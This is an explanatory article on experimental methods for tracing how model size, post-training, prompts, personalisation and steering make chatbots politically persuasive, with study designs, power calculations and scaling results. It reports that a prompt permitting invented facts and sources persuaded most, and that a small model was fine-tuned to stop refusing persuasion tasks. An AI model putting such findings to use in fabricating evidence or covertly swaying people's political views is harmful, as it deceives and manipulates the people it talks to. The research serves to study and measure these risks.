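# Tracing an AI model's persuasiveness to its training and design by controlled changes to the model

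## Why comparing finished models does not show what makes them persuasive

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are language models that have been given further training and a set of instructions. Talking to them can change people's political opinions, and researchers measure the size of this change with randomised experiments. They randomly assign some participants to a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, and others to a control group that gets a neutral conversation or some other filler. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with the position, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, and one point on that scale is called a percentage point (pp).

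Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven commercial models from four companies on more than 19,000 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. This is good evidence that the models differ in persuasiveness but very weak evidence about why, because each company chose its own training text, model sizes, training methods and default behaviour. Any of these could account for the gap between Claude and Grok, and some may partly offset others. Randomly assigning people to models makes the groups of people comparable, but it doesn't control for these differences between the models.

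Even the models' ranking depended on the instructions they were given. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested four models with two instructions, one simply to persuade and the other to persuade with facts and evidence. GPT-5 had the highest estimated persuasiveness of the four under the plain instruction and the lowest under the factual one.

Attribution, in the sense that matters here, is the change in persuasive effect when researchers change one decision about a model and hold the rest fixed. A decision that they can change in this way is a lever. Write *E*(*s*, *t*, *p*) for the persuasive effect of a model with size *s*, training *t* and instructions *p*. The effect attributable to a new kind of training *t′* is then

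*E*(*s*, *t′*, *p*) − *E*(*s*, *t*, *p*).

Comparing two products gives only *E*(*s′*, *t′*, *p′*) − *E*(*s*, *t*, *p*), with all three variables changed at once. Suppose this difference is 4 points. Size might have contributed all 4, or it might have added 6 while training took away 2. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

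The formula also allows the gain from *t′* to differ with model size or instructions, just as the factual instruction helped Claude and hurt GPT-5. An attribution therefore holds for the setting where it was measured, but may not hold in others.

### How a chatbot is built, and where the levers sit

Most companies do not publish the details of how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Two shorter runs of the same kind follow, one on selected material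 such as mathematics and code, the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but will not reliably argue for a position on request.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still trains by predicting text, but it now learns to imitate example conversations whose replies someone has picked as good. Training on judgements of quality comes next and takes two main forms. In preference optimisation, the model trains on pairs of replies, which makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The Olmo 3 assistants went through SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in that order.

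Developers also choose what the scoring system rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the factors the company considers, and explains that their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

At deployment, the operator adds a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator can also give the model information about the user, or have it draft several replies and send only the best one. The table shows the stage at which each factor is introduced.

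| Lever | Where it sits | What researchers change |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Text prediction | The number of parameters, or the total computation spent on this stage |
| Example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Which dialogues the model learns to imitate |
| Preferences and rewards | Preference optimisation, reinforcement learning | Which replies count as better |
| Best-of-k selection | Deployment | Whether a reward model, trained to predict how far a reply will move the listener, picks from *k* candidates |
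| Instructions | System prompt | The strategy that the model is to use |
| Personalisation | Usually the prompt, sometimes training | What information the model has about this particular user |
| Internal activations | Inside the model, while it writes | The strength of a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to raise or lower one trait |

The last row is the least familiar. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) took one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added a vector for warmth and relationship-seeking at strengths from −1 to +1. This produced five variants, from cold and formal to warm and social, with the same parameters and training. The study was about companionship, but the method also suits research on persuasion.

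*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published between January 2022 and October 2025, divides the factors differently. It lists five: the style of interaction, the scale and capability of the model, disclosure that an AI is the author, prompt design, and personalisation. Training is not listed separately, so a company's entire post-training would be counted under "scale and capability". Attributing persuasiveness to its causes requires separating the effects of post-training from the others in that category.

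Commercial releases are especially hard to compare because companies seldom change only one thing at a time. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had combined better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have contributed to the flattery when combined. The company particularly suspected a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but did not confirm that this was the cause. Flattery is a different trait from persuasiveness, but even OpenAI, with access to its own training process, could not determine the cause from the finished release, and outside researchers who compare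 two releases of a chatbot know far less about what changed between them.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"What makes this model persuasive?" can mean several things, and an answer to one is often taken for an answer to another.

Finished products are the right thing to measure when the question is how persuasive a model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, and found the AI systems more persuasive than all of them. Results like these are necessary for knowing what people will encounter in the world, but they do not show which part of building the systems produced the advantage.

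**Which decision made it so?** This is attribution, and it requires at least two versions of a model that differ in a known way.

**Which feature of a model's messages makes them persuasive?** Possible features include the number of facts, the tone, and whether the conversation ends with a request to act. Training and prompting affect a listener only through what the model writes. But a researcher can know that a training step raised persuasiveness without knowing which change in the text was responsible, or establish that factual claims persuade people and still not know which stage of training led one model to make more of them.

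Findings about message features are especially easy to misread, because researchers usually don't assign the features, which arise during the conversation. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a state representative, came with much larger shifts in opinion. But the shift may have come first, since a chatbot may well suggest contacting a representative once the user has begun to agree. Chen and colleagues therefore treat these results as associations, not as evidence of cause.

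An experimenter can get better evidence by imposing the feature. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a version of the AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. This comes much closer to identifying a cause, but the restriction changed length and speed together, so the result does not show how much each mattered.

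### From ranking generations to matching models

Early researchers mainly measured how persuasive models were, then drew conclusions about the causes. In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five Claude models from three generations, divided into a compact class and a larger "frontier" class. Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects where few people have settled views, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated it again. Within each class, every generation scored higher than the one before it, and Anthropic wrote that "as models get larger and more capable, they become more persuasive".

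Those data showed the trend but did not establish the explanation for it. The study compared whole models, and a new generation brings new training text and post-training along with any increase in size. A less prominent comparison in the study came closer to showing what causes a difference in persuasiveness. Anthropic had each model write under four different prompts and averaged the results for the headline scores. Comparing prompts within one model holds the model fixed, and in that comparison the prompt that allowed invented facts and sources was the most persuasive overall.

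Chen and colleagues make the same inference in a much more recent study, concluding that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments show that the newer models beat campaign advertisements, which an older model in a similar study did not, but they cannot show that general capability is the reason. One of their own results does not fit that explanation well. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model they tested, although they describe it as having roughly doubled an earlier OpenAI model's score on a very hard general examination.

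Pooling separate studies does not solve the problem either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria. The studies used different models and also differed in subject matter, in whether people had a conversation or read a single message, and in the outcome measured, which ranged from attitude change to ratings of how effective a message seemed. Any of these differences could explain why one model appeared more persuasive than another.

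Researchers can control the comparison by fine-tuning the models themselves. For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 22 open base models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples. They avoided versions that developers had already fine-tuned, because it is often unclear what data went into them. They also drew the models from families, sets that one developer releases in several sizes with similar training text and a similar architecture. Post-training therefore could not explain a difference in persuasiveness between a small model and a large one, and within a family little besides size could.

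The comparison was still not fully controlled. The two commercial models in the study, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had undisclosed training from their makers. The researchers also selected models of different sizes rather than assigning size at random, so they warned that unobserved differences between the models could have affected the results.

Later studies applied the same idea to more factors. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), varied size, post-training, instructions and personalisation in experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK. It attributed more of the persuasive power of current models to post-training and prompting than to size or personalisation. A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026),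 followed a single model through training and tested it on people after each of three successive stages. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so the study measures what the stage adds to that particular model.

### Who gains from each answer

The question matters politically because different actors control the possible causes of persuasiveness. If persuasiveness comes mainly from size, the most persuasive models will belong to whoever can afford the largest training runs. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as their reason for studying size, warning in their *Science* paper that powerful actors could gain a persuasive advantage that would concentrate their power further. Most of the training expense comes from text prediction. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about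 9 days.

If fine-tuning matters most, a small group can make a persuasive model without paying for the expensive initial training. It can download an open model and train it further, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with a model of 8 billion parameters. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* quotes Kobi Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But a finding that post-training matters more than size does not by itself settle who benefits, because the most effective post-training may be a method that only a leading company has. Hackenburg and colleagues raise both possibilities in the preprint of the same study.

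Instructions are the easiest way to change how persuasive a model is, because they require no training, only access to a model that will comply. The commercial models in Chen and colleagues' two experiments refused in none of the conversations in the first and in one in the second. But the small Llama model that Dalmiere and colleagues started from refused requests to make a text more persuasive, even in a version altered to reduce refusals, and they had to train it further before it would comply.

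These possibilities call for different safeguards. When Anthropic published its comparison in 2024, its usage policy banned using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying. A company can enforce a rule like that against someone who prompts its own chatbot, but not against someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer.

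## Laying out the experiment: what to vary, whom to compare and how many people to ask

An experiment that varies a model's training or design needs enough people talking to each version to distinguish a difference of a point or two from chance. The *Science* paper by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. Many of these adults took part in more than one of the paper's three studies, so the often-quoted figure of 77,000 participants counts some people two or three times.

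| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to January 2025 | March to April 2025 | April to May 2025 |
| Responses | 29,560 | 27,605 | 19,812 |
| Models | 13, from half a billion parameters up to GPT-4o | 2 open, 3 commercial | 4 commercial, including two releases of GPT-4o |
| Main levers | Size, instructions, personalisation | Training for persuasion, instructions, personalisation | Commercial release, best-of-k selection, instructions, personalisation |
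| Share assigned to control | 20% (first conversation) | 5% | 5% |

Nearly everyone in Study 1 had a second conversation, with GPT-4o, which gave the researchers training data. They fine-tuned models for Study 2 on the most persuasive conversations from Study 1, and trained a reward model on a larger set of 56,283 conversations. They then tested the trained versions on newly randomised participants, so they judged the training by conversations that had not been used in it.

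### Crossing the levers

The simplest experiment changes one factor and compares two groups. Testing four factors this way would take four experiments, each with its own participants. A factorial design needs fewer participants because it tests all four in one experiment. The researchers set every factor independently and at random for each person, so each setting of one factor occurs alongside all the settings of the others.

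In the first conversation of Study 1, the survey software picked one of 13 models, one of eight sets of instructions, and whether to personalise the conversation by showing the model the user's initial opinion and reasons. The 208 combinations had about 106 people each on average, and those with the smallest model had about 41, far too few to measure the effect of any one combination. But half of the 22,149 persuasive conversations were personalised, and the two halves had much the same mixture of models and instructions, so all 22,149 help to measure the effect of personalisation. They also help to measure the effect of the instructions.

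Seven of the eight sets of instructions described a strategy:

- giving facts and evidence
- listening at length before arguing (deep canvassing)
- telling stories
- pointing to what other people think
- appealing to the user's moral values
- arguing like a parliamentary debater
- mixing all of these freely

The eighth just told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

A factorial design is best at measuring a lever's main effect, which is its average effect over the settings of the other levers. This average depends on how often the researchers used each setting. Hackenburg and colleagues used each strategy equally often, whereas a campaign would presumably always use the strategy that worked best. If a kind of training helps more with some strategies than with others, its main effect in the experiment will differ from its effect in that campaign.

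Crossing can also be incomplete. In Study 2 the software assigned one of the eight sets of instructions to the ordinary open models and to those with reward-model selection, but not to the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions therefore differ from the others in their instructions as well as their training. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tests whether talking to an AI shifts opinions in the same way as organised public deliberation, fully crosses six models, twelve topics and two conditions (discussion or control), with three-quarters of people assigned to discussion.

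### Choosing issues and measuring opinion

A change that makes a model more persuasive on one issue may not do so on another, so researchers need to choose issues as carefully as models. For the first conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten policy proposals from polls by YouGov, a British polling company. They looked for proposals with moderate initial support, because people who already rate a policy at 95 can move up by only 5 points.

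For later conversations, the researchers used 697 proposals. They took some from topics on YouGov's website and had GPT-4o write others to cover 15 areas of British politics, then removed unclear or unsuitable ones by hand. Study 2 had only about 40 responses per proposal, too few to learn much about any single issue, but its averages did not depend on a handful of topics. About 49% of the 697 proposals leaned towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. This imbalance could affect the average persuasive effect, but it shouldn't favour one version of a model over another, because the issues for every version were drawn at random from the same list.

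Before the conversation, people answered three questions about their assigned proposal on scales from 0 to 100: how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. One proposal was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The researchers reversed the score for the second question and averaged the three. Averaging several questions makes the measurement less noisy, and wording one of them negatively offsets the habit of agreeing with any statement.

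People who are asked for their view beforehand may remember their first answer and stick to it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with GPT-4o, tried to reduce this anchoring by asking only one question about the belief being studied and placing it among two distractors, on social media and climate change. Hackenburg and colleagues accepted more anchoring by having participants answer all three of their questions and then write out their reasons. Anchoring probably shrinks every effect somewhat, but it is less of a threat to comparisons between versions of the model, since everyone answers the same questions.

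It also matters which side the model argues. In the *Science* study the model always argued for the proposal, even to people who already supported it. The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, but among people who initially disagreed it was 15.2. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) instead had the model argue for a claim if the person rated it at 50 or below and against it otherwise. Effects from the two designs are not directly comparable, even though both use a scale from 0 to 100. The second design also makes a control group essential, because someone who gives an unusually high answer by accident will tend to give a lower one next time, and without a control group that would look like persuasion.

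### Assignment, conversation and people who leave

People who wanted to join the *Science* study first had to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model screened out those whose answers were incoherent. This screening happened before people were assigned to groups, so it affected who was in the experiment but could not make the groups differ. Removing people for what they do after assignment is riskier, because the version of the model they talked to may have caused that behavior.

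Conversations ran for between 2 and 10 turns. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns, yet the persuasive conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Researchers instructed the model to argue for the proposal without revealing that its goal was to persuade, and participants learned the purpose afterwards. Most of the control group also talked to an AI, but about something harmless, such as whether dogs or cats make better pets. Talking to a chatbot for several minutes could itself affect people's answers, and the control conversations let researchers subtract that effect.

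Random assignment no longer guarantees comparable groups if people leave at different rates. Depending on the conversation, between 1.7% and 3.5% of those assigned left before giving a final opinion. In the first conversation of Study 1, the rate was 3.1% in the control group and 10.6% among people talking to the smallest model. If the people who gave up on that model were the hardest to persuade, the ones who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was.

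As a check, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in each missing final opinion with the person's initial one, as if the conversation had not changed anyone's opinion in these cases. None of the main conclusions changed. The smallest model's estimated effect fell from 1.24 to 1.13 points. In Study 2, where 4.9% of people talking to GPT-4.5 left compared with 1.5% of the control group, GPT-4.5's estimated effect fell from 11.42 to 10.95 points.

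The check still assumes that people who left would have ended where they started. If those who left the smallest model would instead have ended 10 points lower than similar people who stayed, then with 10.6% missing, the estimate from those who stayed would be about a point too high, which is most of that model's measured effect. For larger models, which had effects of 8 points or more and few people leaving, the same 10-point gap would make little difference. Departure rates also differed much less between instructions (from 2.8% to 4.1% in that conversation) than between models, so comparisons of instructions are less likely to be biased by people leaving.

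A related problem arises when some people have to wait for a partner. In their later contest between AI systems and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each listener to an AI or a human on arrival, but listeners assigned to a human could start only when one was free, and they found a partner less often. The researchers found that neither this difference nor the longer wait explained the AI's advantage.

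### Estimating the effect

With both sets of answers in hand, the main calculation is a regression:

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *e*

Here *Y* is a person's opinion after the conversation and *X* is their opinion before it. *T* is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for people in the control group. The error *e* is the part of *Y* that the other terms don't explain. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared errors, and *b* is the estimated persuasive effect.

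Hackenburg and colleagues used HC2 robust standard errors to express the uncertainty in *b*. The ordinary formula assumes that errors have the same spread in both groups. That is doubtful here, because a persuasive conversation may change some people's views a lot and others' not at all, while a chat about pets should leave nearly everyone's views unchanged.

The regression includes the term *cX* because most of the variation in final opinions has nothing to do with the conversation. People who supported net zero before the conversation mostly still support it afterwards. In one of the regressions from Study 2, *c* was 0.79, so two people who started 10 points apart would on average finish about 8 apart. Accounting for this makes the estimate of the conversation's effect much less noisy.

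Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between groups. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade. At the start, the average opinion was 51.3 in the control group and 49.3 in one treatment group. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size when individual opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points. But 2 points is as large as many of the effects that researchers hope to attribute to a change in the model's training or design, and comparing only the final answers would carry most of that gap into the result.

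For attribution, the more useful comparison is often between two versions of a model, without the control group. If *Ȳ* stands for a group's average final opinion, the difference between the effects of versions A and B is

(*Ȳ*A − *Ȳ*control) − (*Ȳ*B − *Ȳ*control) = *Ȳ*A − *Ȳ*B.

Researchers need a control group to find out whether either version persuades people at all, but not to compare the two versions, because the control group's average cancels out when one version's effect is subtracted from the other's. This may be why the control share could fall from 20% in Study 1 to 5% in Studies 2 and 3, which mostly compared trained versions.

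It is easy to overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' effects by treating the effects as independent when both were measured against the same control group. In Study 3, the effects of two releases of GPT-4o had standard errors of 0.43 and 0.41, which would give their difference a standard error of about 0.59 if they were independent. Comparing the releases directly gives 0.43, because chance variation in the control group affects both estimates equally and cancels out. Using the larger figure loses as much precision as discarding nearly half of the participants.

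A common control is more useful for linking separate studies, where people did not have the same chance of being assigned to each model. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o appeared in all three studies, and its effects were 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 points. GPT-4.5's effect varied more, at 11.42 points in Study 2 and 10.50 in Study 3. A gap of less than a point between models from different studies is therefore weak evidence that one is more persuasive.

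Data with this many models, instructions and issues can be divided in many ways, and at the usual 5% threshold about one test in twenty will look significant when there is no real effect. Preregistration limits the temptation to search for significant results. Researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, so readers can tell predictions from patterns noticed later.

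*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has a table that lists every registered hypothesis with its result, including the hypotheses that failed. One hypothesis was that people in all three conditions would choose sponsored options more often than the 20% expected from random picking. In one condition the figure was 22.4%, too close to 20% to rule out random picking, so the table marks the hypothesis as only partly supported.

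Hackenburg and colleagues registered all three of their studies. Their registered analysis of model size pooled every model, but they did not register the separate analyses of models they had trained uniformly and models that companies had trained in their own ways. They built this distinction into the experiment, so they probably didn't find it by trying many divisions of the data. Still, the separate analyses lack the protection that registration gives the pooled one against being chosen after seeing the data.

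### How many people to ask

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect and how noisy opinions are after adjustment. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that an effect of the chosen size would reach statistical significance in 80% of repeated experiments. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *d*².

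The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *σ* is the residual standard deviation, the typical size of the error left after adjusting for prior opinion, and *d* is the effect to detect. If *σ* is 20 points and *d* is 2 points, each group needs about 1,570 people, or 3,140 in total. Detecting an effect of 1 point would require four times as many people.

In the same formula, *n* grows with the square of *σ*, so asking for people's prior opinions and adjusting for them reduces the number of people needed. If initial and final opinions have a correlation *r*, the adjustment multiplies *σ*² by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, the experiment needs 64% fewer people. The standard errors from Study 2 of the *Science* paper imply a residual standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting a 2-point effect would then take about 920 people per group, compared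 with about 2,550 without adjustment, when the standard deviation is 25.5.

Suppose researchers want to test both fine-tuning and reward-model selection. They make four versions of a model, with neither, either one or both, and divide the same 3,140 people equally among them. Half of the people, 1,570, talk to a version with fine-tuning and half to a version without it, so the main effect of fine-tuning is as easy to detect as before. The test of reward-model selection also uses all 3,140 people. Two separate experiments of that size would need 6,280.

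An interaction is much harder to detect. Here, it is how much more reward-model selection adds to a fine-tuned model than to an ordinary one. Estimating it means combining four averages, each with its own chance error and each based on only a quarter of the people.

| Illustrative question (*σ* = 20, 80% power) | People per version | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Does one lever have an effect of 2 points? (two versions) | 1,570 | 3,140 |
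| Does either lever have a main effect of 2 points? (four versions) | 785 | 3,140 |
| Do their effects interact by 2 points? (four versions) | 3,140 | about 12,500 |
| Do their effects interact by 1 point? (four versions) | about 12,500 | about 50,000 |

The last row is often the realistic one. If a lever adds 2 points on average, an interaction of 2 points could mean that it adds 3 points to one model and 1 to another. Many plausible interactions are smaller than that.

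In Study 2, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 19,000 conversations for the two open models and estimated each main effect with a standard error of 0.22. Their estimate of the interaction between fine-tuning and reward-model selection was −0.26 points, with a standard error of 0.44 and a 95% interval from −1.11 to 0.60. They correctly report no significant interaction, but the experiment had 80% power only for interactions of about 1.2 points or more. The result rules out a large interaction but not a modest one, and smaller experiments that find "no interaction" usually rule out even less.

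### Conversation against a single message

Many earlier experiments gave people a single written message, which is quicker and gives everyone in a group the same text. Whether their results apply to chatbots depends partly on how much conversation adds. In Studies 1 and 3, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people talk to a model and others read a persuasive message of about 200 words written by the same model. The messages moved opinion by 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 points for GPT-4.5. Conversations moved it by a further 2.94 and 3.60 points, so a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

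These direct comparisons between randomly assigned groups are good evidence that the conversations, as the researchers ran them, persuaded people more than single messages did. They don't show that replying to the listener is the reason. A 7-turn conversation contained much more text than a 200-word message and took longer. The models in conversation were also given one of the eight sets of instructions, while the models writing single messages had no assigned strategy. Separating these causes would require another group that reads a text as long as a typical conversation, written with the same strategies, but can't reply.

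A conversation does not always persuade detectably more than a single message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot with a single AI-written message tailored to the reader's demographics. Both made people more likely to say they would have the screening, compared with no message. The trial detected no significant difference between the two, although people chose to spend much longer with the chatbot. This does not show that they work equally well, and a decision about one's own health is very different from a view on taxation. But it does suggest that spending more time in conversation may not increase persuasion in every subject.

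### When a simulated listener can stand in for a person

Recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the listener and report its opinion before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues tested how far to trust such simulated listeners by comparing three kinds. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second had a prompt that also described how several related beliefs depend on one another. The third kept those beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them by a fixed rule after each message. It used a language model only to break the message into arguments and to write replies.

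One of their tests used a persuader that offered no arguments and just stated on every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. The two prompted language models moved about 8 and 10 points further on a 100-point scale under this repetition than under GPT-5's real arguments. In one case, the persuaders were meant to lower the listener's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet. The belief stayed at about 3 out of 100 when GPT-5 argued against the claim, but rose to 92 when the other persuader repeated that it was false. The listener with explicit probabilities moved about 7 points less under repetition than under real arguments.

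The choice of listener matters for attribution because it changed which persuader looked best. When Moore and colleagues ranked five current language models and the repeating persuader, repetition came first with one prompted listener, second with the other, and last with the listener that tracked probabilities. An experimenter relying on either prompted listener could conclude that a change that made a model more repetitive had made it more persuasive.

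The third listener is more plausible, but there is little evidence that it behaves like a person. Its main advantage was that another language model rated its conversations as more human. When the researchers compared the simulated listeners with 76 real people on one claim, all three had almost the same error. The researchers describe that comparison as a pilot.

Simulated listeners are still useful for finding faults in the software, rehearsing an analysis, or cutting a long list of candidate instructions to a few worth testing on people. A mistake there wastes some effort, but researchers can catch it in the later experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model in a similar way. They trained it on conversations with real people, then measured in other real conversations whether its choices worked. A simulation can't establish the size of an effect on people. For a new kind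 of change to the model, it can't be trusted even for the direction of the effect unless researchers have already checked it against human listeners on changes of the same kind.

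## Separating the effect of model size from the effect of training

The effect of size is hard to isolate in commercial models because a company that spends ten times as much on text prediction will usually spend more on post-training too. If the larger model is more persuasive, either kind of spending could be the reason. The confound can also hide an effect of size, because a company may give its latest post-training to a smaller model that it updates often. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues faced this problem with seven of the models they tested, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, because the developers of the seven had trained them in different and mostly undisclosed ways.

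### Giving every model the same conversations

Researchers can separate the two effects by giving open base models of different sizes the same post-training. For Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues used ten base models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on the same 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary dialogues. These conversations taught the models to chat but were not selected for persuasiveness. Study 2 added Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters and the same chat-tuning.

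Using the same chat-tuning recipe for every model rules out better example conversations as the reason for a larger model's advantage. But a large model may learn more from that recipe than a small one. The chat-tuning was also fairly light, and the small model might catch up with heavier post-training.

The two model families also learned from different text before chat-tuning. This matters most for the largest models, because every chat-tuned model trained with more total computation than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen was a Llama. If Meta's text was better than Alibaba's, size would look more important than it is.

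### Putting models of different sizes on one scale

The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of size, since developers train models on very different amounts of text. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spent on the text-prediction stage. For the open models they calculated it as

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is an approximation. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

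The smallest Qwen model had half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 5,000 times as many. Models can rank differently by training compute than by parameter count. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took more than twice as much compute as Qwen1.5 with 14 billion, because Meta trained it on nearly four times as much text.

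For commercial models, the researchers had to rely on estimates, mainly from the research group Epoch AI. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is especially rough. They multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten because industry insiders had suggested that the ratio was about ten.

With a compute figure for every model, they could fit a line through the persuasive effects:

*E* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*) + *e*

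*E* is again a model's persuasive effect, and *e* is the error. The logarithm rises by 1 when compute is multiplied by ten, so *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. Each of the three studies had its own *a*, so the slope *b* came from comparing models within a study. The calculation gave more weight to models with more precisely measured effects and left out all versions with persuasion training.

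A straight line on this scale means that each additional point takes much more computation than the last. Going from 10²² to 10²³ operations adds as many points as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes a thousand times as much additional computation. The researchers also tried a flexible curve, but it did not predict the effects of left-out models significantly better than the line did.

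| Models in the regression | Points per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Uniformly chat-tuned | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Post-trained by their developers | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row gives the best evidence on size and shows a clear effect. The chat-tuned models span about 3.7 orders of magnitude, so the line rises by nearly 7 points from the smallest to the largest.

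Among the developers' own models, the researchers found no reliable effect of size, but the interval is so wide that it just includes the slope for the chat-tuned models. When they fitted both groups together, they estimated a slope 1.41 points lower for the developers' models than for the chat-tuned models, with an interval from −2.76 to −0.13, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

A flatter slope has several possible explanations. The researchers' main concern about these models is that differences in post-training may have obscured the effect of size. Size may also matter less once a model has had extensive post-training. The compute estimates may also be wrong, which would tend to flatten the line. An estimate that is off by a factor of three moves a model by about half an order of magnitude, and the whole group spans only about two and a half orders of magnitude.

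This uncertainty affects the forecast that Hackenburg and colleagues draw from the overall slope. They predict that a model with ten times the compute of the largest current models would be 1.59 points more persuasive, and one with a hundred times the compute 3.19 points. But much of the evidence for that slope comes from open models well below the frontier. The estimated slope was only 0.32 for models with extensive post-training by their developers, which future frontier models will also have. The forecast may still be about right if differences in post-training hid the effect of size in that group, but it is too high if size really matters less for such models.

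### What the study of single messages had found

An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, from 2024, also used uniform fine-tuning, but with single messages instead of conversations. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters.

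This estimate is roughly compatible with the 1.83 points found for conversations, although the two use different units. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold. A gain of 2.9 points per hundredfold increase in compute is about 1.45 points per tenfold increase.

The researchers reported sharply diminishing returns to model size. Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, one of the best commercial models of the time. The benefit of size also varied a lot by issue, from little on affirmative action to much more on healthcare for veterans.

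To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored the messages on length, vocabulary, readability, moral and emotional language, and task completion, meaning whether the model wrote coherently, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted which models were persuasive. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 on task completion had an estimated persuasive effect of about zero. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

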